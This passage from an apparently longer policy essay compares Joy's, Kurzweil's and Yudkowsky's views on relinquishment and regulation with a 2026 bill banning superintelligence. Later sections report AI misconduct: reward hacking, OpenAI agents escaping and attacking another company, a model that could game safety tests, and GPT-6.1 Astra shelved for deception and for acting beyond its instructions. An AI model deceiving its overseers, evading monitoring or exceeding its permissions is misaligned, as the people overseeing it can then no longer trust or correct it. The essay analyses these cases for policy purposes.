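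That goes further than Joy in one respect, since he hoped to stop before the dangerous machines existed. The bill is narrower in most other respects. Joy wanted to limit knowledge in three fields, while Sanders and Casar would restrict one kind of machine and leave people free to study and write about it. Their pause is designed to end in licensing, so that part of the bill is regulation. Only the permanent ban on superintelligence and its precursors is relinquishment in Joy's sense.

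Joy's proposal and the bill differ most in enforcement. Joy relied on an oath and on personal courage. Under the bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". In their summary, the sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Asked about voluntary commitments, Casar told Roll Call that no other industry works that way. Joy's appeal to conscience has still had some success. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

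Unlike Joy, the sponsors also have something to measure. Their figure of 10^25 operations is a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a legal duty applies. ASCI White, the fastest supercomputer of November 2000, would have needed about 65,000 years to perform that many. Training on this scale takes a lot of machinery, so inspectors would have large buildings to visit, contrary to Joy's claim that dangerous work in these fields would require no large facilities. But anyone who obtains the finished model's files can copy them, much as Joy said of ideas, and a threshold on training does nothing to recall them.

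Both proposals have trouble with countries that refuse to join. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) wrote that a pause of some years might be necessary and that the United States certainly needed an AI agency, but he opposed a permanent ban by one country alone. The history of Biopreparat supports him, at least where a rival can cheat in secret. The bill directs the new department to work with the State Department to seek international agreements, and the sponsors' summary adds export controls. However, President Trump had told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

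Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. By November, Casar was discussing a "skinny bill" that would stop only recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design better AI, until people had better control of it. He thought it might attract some Republican support, Reason reported. Under this bill, developers would give up far less than Joy had asked them to, and it targets a mechanism that his essay barely mentioned.

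## Ray Kurzweil's alternative: narrow limits, oversight and defence

Ray Kurzweil was awkwardly placed to answer Joy, because his own forecasts had alarmed Joy. In *Promise and Peril*, published in October 2000, Kurzweil wrote that he often defended Joy against critics who doubted that self-copying machines were feasible. He thought these critics assumed that progress would continue at its present rate, when the rate was rising. But he rejected Joy's remedy. Both men thought people should give up something, but Kurzweil wrote that they differed over the "granularity" of relinquishment. Joy would close broad areas of research, while Kurzweil would give up only specific dangerous designs, an approach he called fine-grained relinquishment, and rely on oversight and defensive technology for the rest.

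### His case against broad bans

Kurzweil argued that useful technologies cannot be separated from dangerous ones. Like Joy, he quoted Kaczynski, but chose a passage arguing that modern technology is a unified system, so nobody can get rid of the bad parts and keep the good ones. Medicine, for instance, depends on progress in chemistry, physics and computing. Kurzweil rejected Kaczynski's conclusion that the whole system should be discarded, and wanted to manage the danger instead. He also thought a ban on nanotechnology would have no obvious target, since many separate projects were making things smaller for their own purposes.

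Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, applied much the same argument to AI. A drone that carries medicine to a hospital can later carry explosives there, and he thought the idea behind general intelligence was so broad that restricting any fundamental AI capability would be very difficult. He is right that helpful and harmful uses are hard to separate. One model can tutor a child and break into a computer, so a ban on the second ability would probably remove some of the first. But the most capable models come from large and expensive training runs, which a state can license while leaving the rest of computing alone. A legislature could therefore ban such models, though the public would lose their useful abilities too.

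The difficulty of separating beneficial from dangerous research is also a problem for Kurzweil's own remedy. Nielsen (2025) argued in *ASI existential risk* that much AI safety work, however well-intentioned, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If that is true, a government can't assume that it can fund defence without increasing the danger.

Kurzweil argued that competition would make giving up technological progress "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". This is plausible for a country that gives up technology in general while its rivals carry on. The argument is much weaker for a country that gives up only one kind of AI, and weaker still if its rivals do the same. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a call for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries scaling up slowly, so that the move to superintelligence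 would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Nobody has yet shown that the two governments could verify such a deal, but if they could, neither would have to fall behind the other in order to stop.

By 2024 Kurzweil also treated competition as a danger in itself. He wrote that military powers would have strong incentives to race for superintelligence, which would make them more likely to neglect safety. His own proposals face the same pressure, because a company that submits to oversight takes on a burden that a rival elsewhere may escape.

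He also warned that bans would drive research underground and leave terrorists or other unscrupulous people with a monopoly on deadly expertise. Drexler's Foresight Institute made a similar argument in its guidelines of June 2000, which said that a 100 per cent effective ban could in theory avoid the risks, but a 99.99 per cent effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who evaded it.

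That objection is serious where a few people with modest equipment can do the work, as may be true of biology. Large AI models are different because training them takes so much computing. If a treaty shut down 99.99 per cent of the world's AI computing, a training run that would have occupied all of it for one day would take evaders 10,000 days, or about 27 years, on what remained. Better methods would shorten the delay, and anyone who stole a finished model could skip the training, but slow evaders would still leave everyone else time to respond. Kurzweil considered who would work underground but not how much slower they would be. That omission was partly excusable in 2000, when nobody knew whether a seed AI would need a building full of machines or one ordinary computer.

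States can hide much more than terrorists can, as the Soviet weapons programme showed. In a press release about the guidelines, an adviser to the Foresight Institute concluded that democracies should pursue nanotechnology vigorously and in public, partly to pre-empt secret work by undemocratic regimes. If democracies followed the same advice for AI, they would start the race that Kurzweil later worried about.

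### The nanotechnology guidelines

Kurzweil proposed narrow bans instead of broad ones, along with professional guidelines, regulatory oversight, technical "immune systems" and computer-assisted police surveillance. He said almost nothing about what the regulators would do, but was more specific about surveillance. He pointed out that intelligence agencies already searched telephone calls for particular words, and he expected hard arguments over whether the police should have a "trap door" into encrypted messages.

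Kurzweil's main example of a narrow limit was the Foresight guidelines, which grew out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Their central rule forbids artificial replicators that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Several design rules would make an accident less likely. A device might depend on an artificial "vitamin" found nowhere in nature, or stop working on a fixed date. It should also encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error scrambles all of it, which would keep the device from evolving.

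The most interesting safeguard is the broadcast architecture, which Kurzweil credited to Ralph Merkle. Most proposed self-copying machines, like all living things, carry a complete set of plans inside them. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) explained how to keep the plans in a central computer instead, which sends instructions to many simple constructors. Each constructor receives an instruction only when it is time to carry it out. A constructor that drifts out of range can't build anything because it has no plans to follow. Freitas and Merkle therefore called the arrangement "inherently safe".

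They pointed out that living cells already work this way internally. The nucleus sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins to order. Yet Kurzweil wrote that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology. Both statements can be true because, although a ribosome can't copy itself without the nucleus, the cell carries its nucleus with it. The broadcast architecture is safe because it keeps the central computer somewhere else, under human control.

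This design does not stop a malicious builder from putting the plans back on board. The guidelines were also voluntary. They said later versions might become enforceable through laboratory certificates, random inspections and stiff penalties, but they endorsed no treaty, for fear that only rule-following countries would obey it. Joy took part in a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested that developers should have to carry insurance, but neither an insurer nor a developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere.

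Zyvex, a nanotechnology firm, was the first company to support the guidelines. According to Freitas and Merkle, who both worked there, its chief executive wanted funding agencies to require a pledge to follow them before paying for advanced work. Kurzweil was on Zyvex's board by 2003. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the rules "a bit too cautious" but easy to relax later. Nobody could yet build the machines that the rules prohibited, so firms gave up nothing by pledging. Their early support is therefore weak evidence of whether firms would keep the pledge once they could build such machines.

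Drexler then made the central rule even easier to follow. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported a paper in which he said that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, though runaway replicators remained physically possible. This is the best case for fine-grained relinquishment, because people can give up the dangerous design and keep nearly all of the benefit.

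### Whether software could have the same safeguards

Some of these rules have rough equivalents in AI. A company that keeps its model on its own servers and sends users only the answers is doing something like broadcasting, because the users never hold the plans. Advanced chips act somewhat like an artificial vitamin, since no model can run without hardware that people manufacture. The guideline against evolution in self-replicating systems resembles a limit on AI that improves itself.

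The analogies are weakest for the greatest danger, a seed AI. A constructor is harmless because it is simple and its plans are stored elsewhere, whereas a seed AI would run on the computer that holds its plans and would understand them. The ordinary chips it would run on are also everywhere, unlike a vitamin that exists only in a laboratory. In chapter 8 of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil conceded that the barriers in the broadcast architecture work only because the machines behind them lack intelligence, and he thought an intelligent machine would easily get round them.

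A narrow limit might still apply to the people who build AI. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of cautious safety work. Other AI development and very fast economic growth continue. Both this deal and the narrower bill that Casar has discussed are fine-grained relinquishment in Kurzweil's sense. But AI companies would lose something they value under this limit, because they want their models to help with research, whereas Drexler could tell manufacturers that they did not need replicators. Inspectors would also have to decide when ordinary help had become a runaway process.

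### The computer virus as evidence

Kurzweil's main evidence that defence can keep up was the response to computer viruses, self-copying entities that had not existed a few decades earlier. An "immune system" of protective software had developed, and the destruction of networks that people had feared had not happened. Kurzweil put the damage from viruses at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit of computers and networks.

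He gave no calculation, and the number is hard to believe. The research firm Computer Economics estimated that viruses cost the world about 17 billion dollars in 2000. If that was a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit, computers and networks were worth 17 trillion dollars that year, about half of world economic output. Such damage estimates were very loose, and some benefits of computers never appear in economic statistics, so he may have been right. But he soon stopped using the figure. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he called the damage only "a small fraction of the benefit", and he kept that wording in his book.

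Even a correct ratio would be the wrong measure of an existential risk, which depends on the worst case rather than average damage. Networks recovered from each computer virus, and Kurzweil described their protection as having developed through incremental responses to each new challenge. Yet he wrote in the same chapter that nobody can rely on trial and error against existential risks. By his own standard, then, computer viruses are a poor precedent for the dangers he was discussing. The viruses of 2000 also lacked the intelligence to plan around a defence.

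Kurzweil foresaw the objection that computer viruses don't kill people. In 2000 he accepted that they lacked the lethal potential of a plague, but argued that this strengthened his case. Because viruses are mostly harmless, he reasoned, more people are willing to release them and society is relaxed about stopping them. Fewer people would create a deadly replicator, and the response to it would be much more intense. By 2003 he had added that software failures could sometimes kill, since software was used to monitor patients and fly aircraft.

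Kurzweil's answer makes sense for vandals, who probably would hesitate to commit mass murder. It does not address groups like Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to kill, and an intense response is of little use after a disaster that nobody survives. The answer is weaker still for AI, because the people who build a dangerous system may mean no harm and not expect to kill anyone, so the thought of doing so would not deter them.

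There were also signs that knowing how to repair a flaw was not enough. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes and disabled the computers of an emergency call centre near Seattle. Microsoft had published a repair for the flaw it exploited six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it.

The surge of software flaws that AI found in 2026 makes this gap more important. Kurzweil could fairly call it his immune system at work, since a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it before anyone exploits it. But attackers can use the same search, and OpenAI's escaped agents used their skill to break into another company. After a flaw is reported, someone has to confirm it, write a repair that breaks nothing else and get it onto every machine that runs the program, while an attacker needs only one machine that has missed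 it. If repairs don't speed up as much as discoveries, the list of known weaknesses will grow. Networks have survived, as Kurzweil expected, but that doesn't show that defence is keeping pace.

### What he conceded in *The Singularity Is Near*

Chapter 8 repeats much of *Promise and Peril*, but its tone is more worried. Kurzweil calculated how fast "gray goo" might spread. He assumed that living things contain about 10^45 carbon atoms and that one tiny robot would use a million of them, so converting all life would take 10^39 robots. Starting from one robot, that would require about 130 doublings, which would take a little over three and a half hours at 100 seconds each. Modern estimates of the carbon in living things are tens of thousands of times lower, but this removes only about fifteen doublings, or 25 minutes.

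Kurzweil thought that in practice the robots would need weeks to travel round the world, and people would notice. An attacker could avoid this by first scattering a few robots everywhere, too thinly for anyone to detect. About fifty more doublings would then complete the attack in some ninety minutes. Kurzweil concluded that a defence must be in place beforehand. Robert Freitas had suggested stationing factories that could make defenders unable to copy themselves. Kurzweil thought this would work at first, but that the defenders would eventually have to replicate in the wild. The Foresight rule forbids this, so he loosened his narrow limit with exceptions for these defenders and for probes sent to other planetary systems.

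Joy had warned that such a shield could attack what it was meant to protect. Kurzweil replied that nobody would give up their immune system for fear of autoimmune disease. But germs already exist, whereas the first self-copying robots in the wild might be the defenders themselves. Kurzweil seems to have recognised the problem. In an invented conversation in the book, Charles Darwin asks what would happen if a hacker altered the defenders' software, and a character called Ray answers only that "we'll have to be careful about that, won't we?"

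Kurzweil conceded far more about superintelligence. He called intelligence "inherently impossible to control" and wrote that no purely technical strategy would work, because a greater intelligence would always get round a lesser one's measures. He found Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI useful for discussion, but thought nobody could yet guarantee that a future AI would hold human values. His main strategy was to foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society, in the hope that AI would absorb them. He admitted that this was vague and "certainly not foolproof".

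Kurzweil also relied on the market. He argued that if AI develops in small steps and customers can reject each one, it will come to embody widely shared values. In a soft takeoff, this might work for faults that customers can see. Customers would not catch a system that behaved well until it no longer had to, or one that a laboratory used only internally. A hard takeoff would skip most of the steps at which they could reject it.

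If nobody can control a superintelligence once it exists, the obvious time to intervene is before anyone builds one. Kurzweil rejected this because he thought only a worldwide totalitarian state could halt progress on so many fronts. Yet his own programme seems more intrusive than inspecting large computing centres. He expected people to have software running in their bodies and brains by the 2020s, and thought governments would sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor it.

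Kurzweil was also growing impatient with existing regulation. He argued that defences against computer viruses had succeeded in an industry with almost no rules, while slow approval of medicines was holding back defences against engineered diseases. He claimed that each year's delay in heart disease treatments led to a million American deaths. Heart disease killed about 650,000 Americans a year at the time, so even a perfect cure could not have saved that many. His complaint about delay may still be sound, but it is hard to reconcile with his earlier call for oversight, since his best example of a successful defence had developed with almost none.

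### The influenza genome

In October 2005 scientists announced that they had reconstructed the influenza virus of 1918, which had killed about 50 million people, and the US government put its full genome in a public database. Kurzweil called for the genome's removal almost at once, in KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* (2005). Later that month, in the *New York Times* article *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called the publication "extremely foolish" and compared the genome to the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They thought it was more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb, because a builder would need no plutonium and the virus could kill tens of millions of people.

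Kurzweil and Joy proposed that scientists publish particular findings, such as a mutation that helps to explain the virus's severity, but share the full sequence only with researchers who could give security assurances. They also wanted international agreements among scientific organisations and a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses. The proposals limited access to knowledge, as Joy wanted, but narrowly enough to leave the field open and with money for defence, as Kurzweil wanted. Their agreement suggests that the quarrel of 2000 had been partly about how broad the limits should be.

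The article is hard to reconcile with *The Singularity Is Near*, published only weeks earlier. In the book, Kurzweil argued that defenders controlled computer viruses because knowledge about them was widely available, and that restricting it would have made matters far less stable. Supporters of publishing the influenza genome argued much the same, saying it could help scientists to detect and resist a future pandemic. Kurzweil's two positions are consistent only if the right policy depends on how fast defenders can act. A programmer may be able to repair a flaw within days of learning about it, while a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Kurzweil never stated that rule, but it is a better guide than his general preference for openness. It would favour keeping a software flaw found by AI private until a repair is ready.

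The genome stayed public, and no one is known to have used it as a weapon. That is reassuring but proves little about whether publishing it was wise. When Kurzweil reissued the article in 2020, he wrote that the issue was as important as ever.

### His recent statements

Kurzweil's 2024 essay is friendlier to regulation than his 2005 book. He welcomed the European Union's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries pledged to prioritise safe AI development. He wrote that early rules would inevitably contain mistakes and that the key question was how quickly policymakers could learn from them. That is a sensible standard for a soft takeoff. He still doubted that people could supervise a superintelligence by asking it to explain itself, because even the best human Go player could not entirely follow the reasoning of a program that played far better.

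Kurzweil described himself as cautiously optimistic, and he wanted the powers of AI to be "broadly distributed" so that its effects would reflect the values of humanity as a whole. Broad distribution guards against one group seizing control, but it also gives dangerous abilities to more people, which was his objection to publishing the influenza genome. Nielsen considers the fundamental danger to be this easier access to dangerous abilities, along with the power that superintelligence would confer, whether or not a machine ever escapes control.

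Kurzweil's optimism now depends heavily on people merging with machines. He expects brain-computer interfaces to start adding to human thought in the 2030s, and human thinking to be largely nonbiological by the end of that decade. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that he became an adviser in September 2026 to Subsense, which is developing an interface that needs no surgery. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), published that November, he said that AI "did not come from Mars" and described it as a way for people to expand who they are.

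Humans also built nuclear weapons, so a technology's human origin is little evidence that it is safe. The merger argument also depends on the interfaces arriving before superintelligence. If they don't, superintelligence will not be "us" in any sense that protects people who have not merged with it. Two other contributors to the Fortune feature raised problems that would remain even if the interfaces came first. The philosopher Susan Schneider warned that after enough enhancement, someone may no longer be the same person. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked whose values an AI should follow when different parts of humanity disagree.

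## The Singularity Institute's case against regulation, 2001

Kurzweil had asked for regulatory oversight without saying what the regulators would do. In June 2001, Yudkowsky tried to predict their actions and concluded that they would probably make a catastrophe more likely. His argument fills the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* (chapter 6 in the current edition, though critics of the time cite its passage on regulation as section 4.2.1). Unlike Lanier or Dertouzos, he did not think the danger was remote. He classed most forms of unfriendly AI as existential risks that would end in sudden extinction, and he pointed out that Bostrom had ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" as the fourth most probable of eleven such disasters.

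### Why delay would make matters worse

The argument starts from the growth of computing power. Single chips were getting faster, large parallel machines were improving more quickly, and the combined power of all the computers on the internet was growing fastest. Nobody knew how much computing power an AI would need. Yudkowsky thought it probably depended on how clever the researchers were, because more computing power makes the problem easier. He pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a line on a graph. The line was far above the human level in 2001 but slowly falling, and the best AI projects were peaks below it. When the line reached the tallest peak, that project would create AI.

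He saw no reason for making an AI Friendly to get easier in the same way. Friendliness depends on architecture, content and depth of understanding, which faster chips do not provide. In 2001 only an extraordinary genius could have built an AI, and such a person would probably have been clever enough to make it Friendly too. After enough years of better hardware, people who did not know how to make an AI Friendly would be able to build one. Later still, "any good hacker" might manage it, and a global network with a million times the power of a human brain might even produce an AI by accident. More computing power would also speed up a hard takeoff once it began.

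Yudkowsky listed five "dynamics" that would decide how this went:

- The intelligence needed to create AI, which falls as computing power rises.
- The intelligence needed to invent a workable theory of Friendliness, which stays constant relative to computing power.
- The intelligence needed to apply such a theory once somebody has invented it.
- The intelligence needed to accept that Friendliness is necessary.
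- How much differences in researchers' intelligence affect progress, compared with differences in funding and luck.

If smarter researchers still make faster progress once AI is easy to build, the leading project will probably be one of the better ones at safety, and humanity will be "safer, though not safe". If money matters more than talent, the richest project may win even if its staff don't understand the danger. Safety would then depend on how many people in the field had learned and accepted a workable theory of AI safety, which is why Yudkowsky was keen to spread his own.

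Yudkowsky's argument is weakest in its claim about inventing the theory of Friendliness. The difficulty of inventing it may not depend on computing power, but it could still fall over time. Researchers could work on Friendliness during a delay, and each result they published would leave less for others to discover. Delay therefore helps careless developers through cheaper computing and careful ones through better theory, and Yudkowsky did not show that the first effect is larger. It may well have been in 2001, when hardly anyone worked on Friendliness and a huge industry was improving chips. The argument also assumes that a delay would slow AI research but not hardware. A rule limiting computing power would keep the difficulty of building AI roughly where it was.

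He also thought that safety would take little extra work. He expected even a "go-for-broke" project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. If the rest took 1,000 years of programmers' work, Friendliness would add at most 100, and a rival that skipped it would save at most about 9 per cent of the total. Differences in funding or talent could easily outweigh that. If he was right, a careful developer would lose little ground to competitors, and there would be less for regulation to correct.

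Yudkowsky presented the estimate as a prediction of his theory, with an exception. Given enough computing power, developers could use "directed evolution", generating many programs and keeping the best performers, instead of designing an AI by hand. Friendliness would then be harder and could take up most of the programmers' effort, so a project that neglected it would finish ahead of the others. He thought humanity might survive that situation with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred.

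That exception describes the present better than his main case does. Companies now train their models with large amounts of computing and reward the behaviour they want, which differs from directed evolution but has a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "reward hacking", in which a model earns high rewards without doing what its trainers intended. It also reports that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running the models it covers, and that tighter security has brought "great cost and delays" to research. These figures do not directly refute the estimate, because they do not measure programmer-hours and because monitoring is a check on models that may not be benevolent. But they make it hard to believe that safety takes too few resources to affect a race.

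### The arithmetic of a failed ban

Yudkowsky thought people choose badly between existential risks because they find all of them equally unacceptable. In his example, one policy offers a 5 per cent chance of avoiding the risk entirely and a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk, while a second policy accepts a 20 per cent risk for certain. The overall risk under the first policy is 85.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.90), more than four times the risk under the second. Someone who sees any existential risk as total disaster may still prefer the first, because only that policy offers a chance of avoiding the risk entirely.

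Yudkowsky's arithmetic is right, and the mistake is easy to make. But he invented the numbers, and they had changed within weeks. In a mailing-list message of 30 April 2001, he had given the ban a 1 per cent chance of success and put the risk after a failure at 60 per cent, for a total risk of 59.4 per cent. Whether a ban is the worse choice depends on these numbers. If *s* is the chance that it succeeds, *f* the risk if it fails and *a* the risk if nobody attempts it, the ban is safer whenever (1 − *s*) × *f* is less than *a*.

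| Chance the ban succeeds | Risk if it fails | Overall risk with the ban | Risk without a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 85.5% | 20% |
| 1% | 60% | 59.4% | 20% |
| 5% | 21% | 19.95% | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 45% | 50% |

The top two rows are Yudkowsky's, and the others show how the answer can change. With his figures of 90 per cent risk after a failed ban and 20 per cent without a ban, a ban would need about a 78 per cent chance of success to be worth trying. But if failure raises the risk only from 20 to 21 per cent, even a ban with a 5 per cent chance of success is slightly safer than no ban. His conclusion therefore depends much less on the small chance of success than on the assumptions that a failed ban is disastrous and that the risk without one is as low as 20 per cent. A reader who doubted that anyone could build a Friendly AI would have put that risk much higher.

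The April message was a reply to Eugen Leitl, who feared powerful AIs with agendas of their own and wanted developers to "hold the horses until we're ready". The delay Leitl wanted would be worthwhile even if it only cut the risk from 20 to 15 per cent. Yudkowsky answered that Leitl would have to explain why slowing down lowers the risk, in as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it raises it. That was a fair demand, but it means that the dispute was about the effects of delay, which the example assumes. The example also leaves out regulation, such as licences or inspections, which would try to reduce the 20 per cent risk.

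### Why he expected a law to fail

Yudkowsky did not want Congress to enact even his own theory. He had heard many proposals to make some feature of AI compulsory, and in every case the feature was supposed to be "unbreakable", "nonremovable" or something similar. He called this the adversarial attitude, which treats an AI as a human-like enemy with a natural desire for dominance that rules must restrain. He thought an AI would have no such desire unless something put it there, and that if an AI stopped wanting to be Friendly, its makers had already lost.

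In Yudkowsky's design, the AI treats what its programmers tell it about right and wrong as evidence, so that it can later discover and correct their mistakes. A legislator worried about an AI rebellion would probably see this as a loophole and forbid it, which would lock in any errors the programmers had made. Yudkowsky concluded that the most plausible-sounding rules, and the only ones a state could enforce in practice, would be requirements such as Asimov's laws with no way to override them.

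Legislators have mostly not required developers to put unbreakable commands into machines. Rules such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice instead govern a company's precautions. In a 2026 document about its compliance with both, OpenAI describes how it assesses and reduces risks such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Sanders–Casar bill is closer to his prediction, since it would outlaw systems able to modify their own functions, an ability his design depends on.

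The developers have also adopted some of what Yudkowsky called the adversarial attitude. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), safeguards that block harmful actions, and close monitoring, alongside work on alignment, or making models behave as people intend. Yudkowsky could reply that developers need these restraints only because they have not solved Friendliness. But until they solve it, a legislator who asks for restraints is not obviously more confused than the experts.

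Yudkowsky's most careful objection concerns enforcement. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a nanotechnology device has the encrypted blueprint that the Foresight guidelines ask for and, with more trouble, could check whether an AI treats its programmers' statements as evidence. But Friendliness also required that the programmers and the AI keep working towards the same ends, and that the programmers avoid rationalising when they explained morality to the AI, and he saw no way to verify either.

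He compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, code divided into parts that people can change separately. Programmers who understand the idea will do it anyway, and a law can only make the others write code that looks modular. He did not believe that any law could guarantee a Friendly AI and also let a court check compliance objectively.

He was probably right, but very few laws meet that standard. Building codes don't guarantee that a building will stand, but they are worth having because inspectors catch some of the unsafe ones. A rule about AI would be useful if it lowered the risk by more than its side effects raised it. A law can also require tests of what a system does without specifying how it works inside, much as drug regulators require trials. But unlike a drug, a sufficiently clever AI might recognise that it was being tested and behave well until the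 tests were over, and the law would then certify an unsafe system.

Yudkowsky also thought that giving official status to any one theory would be "poisonous" to progress, because people would start using political influence instead of arguments. He expected to improve his own theory with time and experience, and by 2004 his institute was promoting a different one, Collective Volition. A statute based on the 2001 version would already have been out of date. A legislature could have let an agency revise the rules, but he did not discuss that option. If the theory was too immature for Congress to adopt, it was also too immature to build a superintelligence on, which is a reason for the delay he opposed.

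He was equally doubtful about a review board of prestigious but elderly scientists. He asked why a committee would solve the problem of Friendliness if it could not solve the problem of AI. He accepted that the board could do some good without understanding the theory better than the best researchers, or even the average ones, as long as at least one leading project was less competent than the board. He weighed that benefit against the chaos the board might cause by enforcing its ideas on all the other projects.

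Yudkowsky's condition is easier to meet than he implied. If ten leading projects each had an independent one in ten chance of being less competent than the board, the probability that at least one of them was less competent would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. That project matters because, by his own account, a single unfriendly superintelligence could kill everyone. The harm to the other projects would depend on the board's powers. If it could only withhold permission, it could not force a bad design on a good team, though it might delay that team long enough for a worse one to overtake it.

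Like Kurzweil, he thought a ban would favour whoever evaded it, making the most advanced project far more likely to belong to a fringe group or rogue state that cared less about Friendliness. Even a general belief that such research was irresponsible might have this effect. The argument is weaker against licensing, which lets careful developers work in the open unless the conditions are so burdensome that they leave or hide.

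Yudkowsky ended with the ethical argument that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" works badly as a social process, because it breaks down as soon as a second person makes the same demand. Yet earlier in the same work he thought it likely that a Friendly superintelligence would become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the whole solar system that would stop anyone from coercing anyone else. His defence was that the AI would make that choice itself, giving its programmers' morality no more weight than anybody else's. But everyone else would have to trust the programmers to have built such an AI, without having had a vote on whether to take the risk.

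### Relinquishment and selective support

Yudkowsky objected to Joy's use of the word "we". He wrote that saying "we" must relinquish a technology assumes a unity that humanity does not have. With such unity, he argued, "we" could more easily decide to end world hunger. At most, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI, but Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip power, would bring AI within reach of states outside the agreement, then of factions, and then of "a lone hacker in a basement". He suggested that anyone who hoped to stop the progress of computing should first try abolishing nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

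A quarter of a century later, no lone hacker has overtaken the large companies. The nuclear comparison also supports Yudkowsky's case less than it seems to, because states that failed to abolish nuclear weapons still slowed their spread. Yudkowsky accepted that relinquishing development could make sense if delaying a dangerous technology by a few years was worth letting a noncompliant state or faction get it first. For AI, whether the delay is worth that risk depends largely on what safety researchers could do with the extra years.

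He thought relinquishment appealed to people because they flinch from a threat and then feel a need to do something about it, even if it makes matters worse. He expected supporters of a ban not to notice, or care, if their campaign helped unfriendly projects. This may be true of some supporters, but it is not evidence about whether a ban would work. A critic could equally say that people who enjoy building AI are inclined to believe that building it is the safest course.

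He recommended selective support, which means choosing a preferred technology and speeding up its development. Its great practical advantage is that it works on any scale. A single donor or programmer can help a favoured project at once, whereas a campaign for a law achieves little until it has enough political power to pass one. SIAI launched its own Friendly AI project, urged other projects to adopt Friendliness, and spread *Creating Friendly AI* as widely as it could.

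Yudkowsky wanted AI to come before nanotechnology because an AI, unlike other technologies, could have a conscience. A Friendly AI working on nanotechnology could enthusiastically develop defences and refuse to design weapons. Success with AI would therefore reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI. That reasoning is sound if the AI is Friendly, but otherwise selective support brings the greater danger forward. Supporters also cannot easily limit the enthusiasm they create to safe AI.

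SIAI also published voluntary guidelines on Friendly AI in 2001, with *Creating Friendly AI* as background. The guidelines recommended design features that projects might soon need to remain compatible with Friendliness later. Yudkowsky thought informal pressure from people who understood the theory was much better than formal requirements. Lists of features, test problems and measures of performance could help those people judge a project, but not replace their judgement. Informal pressure can adapt to new ideas faster than a statute, but a developer who works in secret or does not believe in the danger can ignore it.

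### Whether the best researchers are the best safeguard

Yudkowsky argued against regulators on the grounds that a force for Friendliness already existed, since "the most advanced projects will have the brightest AI researchers", who were the most likely to be able to handle the problem. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard called SIAI's neglect of the political process a fundamental error. Yudkowsky's argument holds only if talent for building AI carries over to making it safe and talented people are free to act on what they know. Events in 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on both conditions.

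After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), every major AI laboratory had recently reported cyber incidents. Having some of the best researchers in the field evidently did not prevent serious mistakes.

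OpenAI's response was more reassuring. It paused some of its training for two weeks, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI said it restarted a large training run on 28 August after setting stricter requirements. But according to Axios, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause. Leading developers can therefore disagree about what safety requires, and Yudkowsky's premise gives no way to tell which of them is right.

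The clearest test came a month later, on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. But it showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Researchers raised these concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026).

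This is good evidence for part of Yudkowsky's claim. The company's own researchers found the problem, and OpenAI gave up a more capable product because of it. A committee of elderly scientists might not have known what to look for. But the same company had also trained the model, and had made it more capable without making it honest enough to release. On Yudkowsky's graph, that looks like the later, more dangerous stage, when people can build an AI but don't know how to make it Friendly.

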